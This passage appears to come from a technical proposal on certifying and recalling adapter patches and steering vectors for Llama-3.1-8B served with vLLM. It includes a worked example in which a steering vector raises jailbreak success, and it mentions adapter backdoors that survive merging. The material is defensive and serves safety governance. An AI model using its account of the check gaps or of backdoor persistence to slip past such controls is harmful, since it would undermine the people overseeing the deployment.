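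A team with a good idea for a new combination has to wait for approval, but it can experiment at the private tier in the meantime, as teams do with single patches.

Merging makes the rule easier to enforce. vLLM applies only one adapter to each prompt, so a user who wants two would normally merge them into a new file first. That file has a new digest and no certificate, so the server rejects it at step 2. If someone merges an adapter into the base model instead, the base-model digest comparison fails at step 4.

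### Changes that end a certificate

A certificate can become useless without anyone touching the patch. Like Aharon and colleagues' mislabelled adapter, a patch can load into a different version of its base model without an error and no longer work properly. These are the rules proposed here:

| Change | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| New base weights, tokenizer or chat template | It ends, and the patch needs all six tests again |
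| A precision that isn't listed | It doesn't apply until the patch passes the declared-effect and refusal tests at that precision |
| A strength between two certified values | It still applies to a plain steering vector, but not to a patch with a gate |
| Another patch loaded alongside | It doesn't apply, and the set needs its own certificate |
| New tools for the model, such as email | It doesn't apply until the patch passes the planted-secrets test |
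| New version of the serving software | The certifier suspends it until a sample of earlier answers comes out the same |
| Conversion to another file format | The new file needs a new certificate, but can reuse the results if its numbers and settings are identical |
| Theft of the certifier's signing key | The company suspends it until someone establishes which signatures are genuine |
| New name or folder | It still applies, because the digest is the same |

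The server can detect most of these changes at steps 4 to 6. It can't detect a stolen key or a new tool in another part of the product, so someone has to report those to the certifier.

A newly discovered jailbreak should prompt a retest of the patch, and the result determines whether to start a recall. The discovery alone doesn't end the patch's certificate, since the patch may resist the jailbreak.

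### How a recall works

A recall withdraws a patch that is already in use. In the procedure proposed here, the certifier first signs a revocation, a short notice with the patch's digest, the time and the reason. From then on, every server refuses to load the patch. A server that checks certificates only at load time would keep running a patch it had already loaded, so each server should also repeat step 3 every few minutes.

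The company then looks for every place where the patch is running. vLLM can list the name, location and base model of each adapter on a server, but not the digest. Searching by name would miss a renamed copy, and might find a harmless adapter that has replaced the bad one under the same name. The company therefore needs the log of digests from step 7.

Unloading an adapter can be awkward on servers with the safest configuration, where adapters are preloaded and runtime loading is off. vLLM's unload command works only when runtime loading is on, so the operator has to remove the bad adapter from the preload list and restart the server. Until then, the proxy can block requests that name the adapter. Companies should practise this in advance, because restarting every server at once would interrupt the service.

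A steering vector can also keep affecting outputs after it is removed. Servers often store the model's working data for a prompt and reuse it when another prompt opens with the same text. If the vector was active when the model first read that text, the stored data may still contain its effect. vLLM has a command to clear this store, but only in a development mode that operators are told never to enable in production. A restart solves this problem as well.

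After the patch itself, a recall has to cover the patches and models made from it. A backdoor like Liu and colleagues' survives merging into other adapters, so removing only the original file would leave the backdoor in those adapters. The parent-patches field in the record lists the derived patches and models that their makers declared.

To find undeclared copies of a recalled adapter, an investigator could subtract the base model's weights from a suspect model's and compute the cosine between the difference and the adapter's changes. For two random changes to a square attention matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine would typically be about 0.0002, so even a weak overlap might stand out. Unrelated adapters can be somewhat similar, and complicated merging methods would make the result less clear, so a match is a reason to investigate further. The company should rebuild affected models from the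 clean base instead of subtracting the recalled adapter.

When a patch is recalled, saved outputs from the patched model also need checking, because customers may have followed its advice, its code may now be in a product, or someone may have used its outputs to train another model. The log records when the patch was active, so only outputs from that period need checking.

Finally, the company tells the people affected. The notice should give the patch's digest, the base model, the dates, the kind of harm and what to do next. If the patch is on a public hub, the maker can post the revocation and withdraw the file, but can't remove copies from other people's computers. Users who check digests against a revocation list will be protected, but others will have to see the notice to learn of the recall.

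### The lowercase vector in a recall

Suppose the lowercase vector has passed all six tests, received its certificate and run for 30 days on 12 servers in a chat service. One morning at nine, a researcher reports a new jailbreak that seems to work unusually well on the service.

The certifier has testers try the jailbreak with 100 harmful requests. The base model answers 10 of them, and it answers 38 when the vector is applied. This increase of 28 percentage points is far too large to be chance and well above the plan's limit of ten. At 9:40 the certifier signs a revocation for the vector's digest. The servers check for revocations every five minutes, so by 9:45 all of them have stopped applying the vector, and users see capital letters in the answers again.

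Engineers search the log for the digest and find a thirteenth copy on a test server, under the name "style-v2". The patch records list two more files made from the vector. One is the vector converted to llama.cpp's format, with a different digest but the same numbers. The other adds the vector to a second vector, which is for short answers. The certifier revokes the converted file straight away and suspends the combination until someone tests it against the new jailbreak. The engineers then restart the servers a few at a time to clear the stored prompts.

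The service has saved 600,000 answers from those 30 days. The staff first search the requests for the jailbreak's wording, since those conversations are the most likely to contain harmful answers. They then run an automatic judge over the rest and read everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't. If attackers have already exploited the weakness and the service counts as part of a product covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the company may also have to report the weakness.

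The company has also shared the vector publicly, so it posts the signed revocation on the download page. The notice explains that the file makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct easier to jailbreak at strength 2, though it isn't malicious. People who use the vector privately to format their own notes may decide to keep it.

The maker can try to fix the vector with Li and Kasneci's cleaning method, or compute a new one from different texts. Either way, the result has a new digest and goes through all six tests, with the new jailbreak added to the plan. The old certificate stays in the register, marked as revoked. If someone later restores the old vector from a backup, the server will find its digest in the register and refuse to load it.
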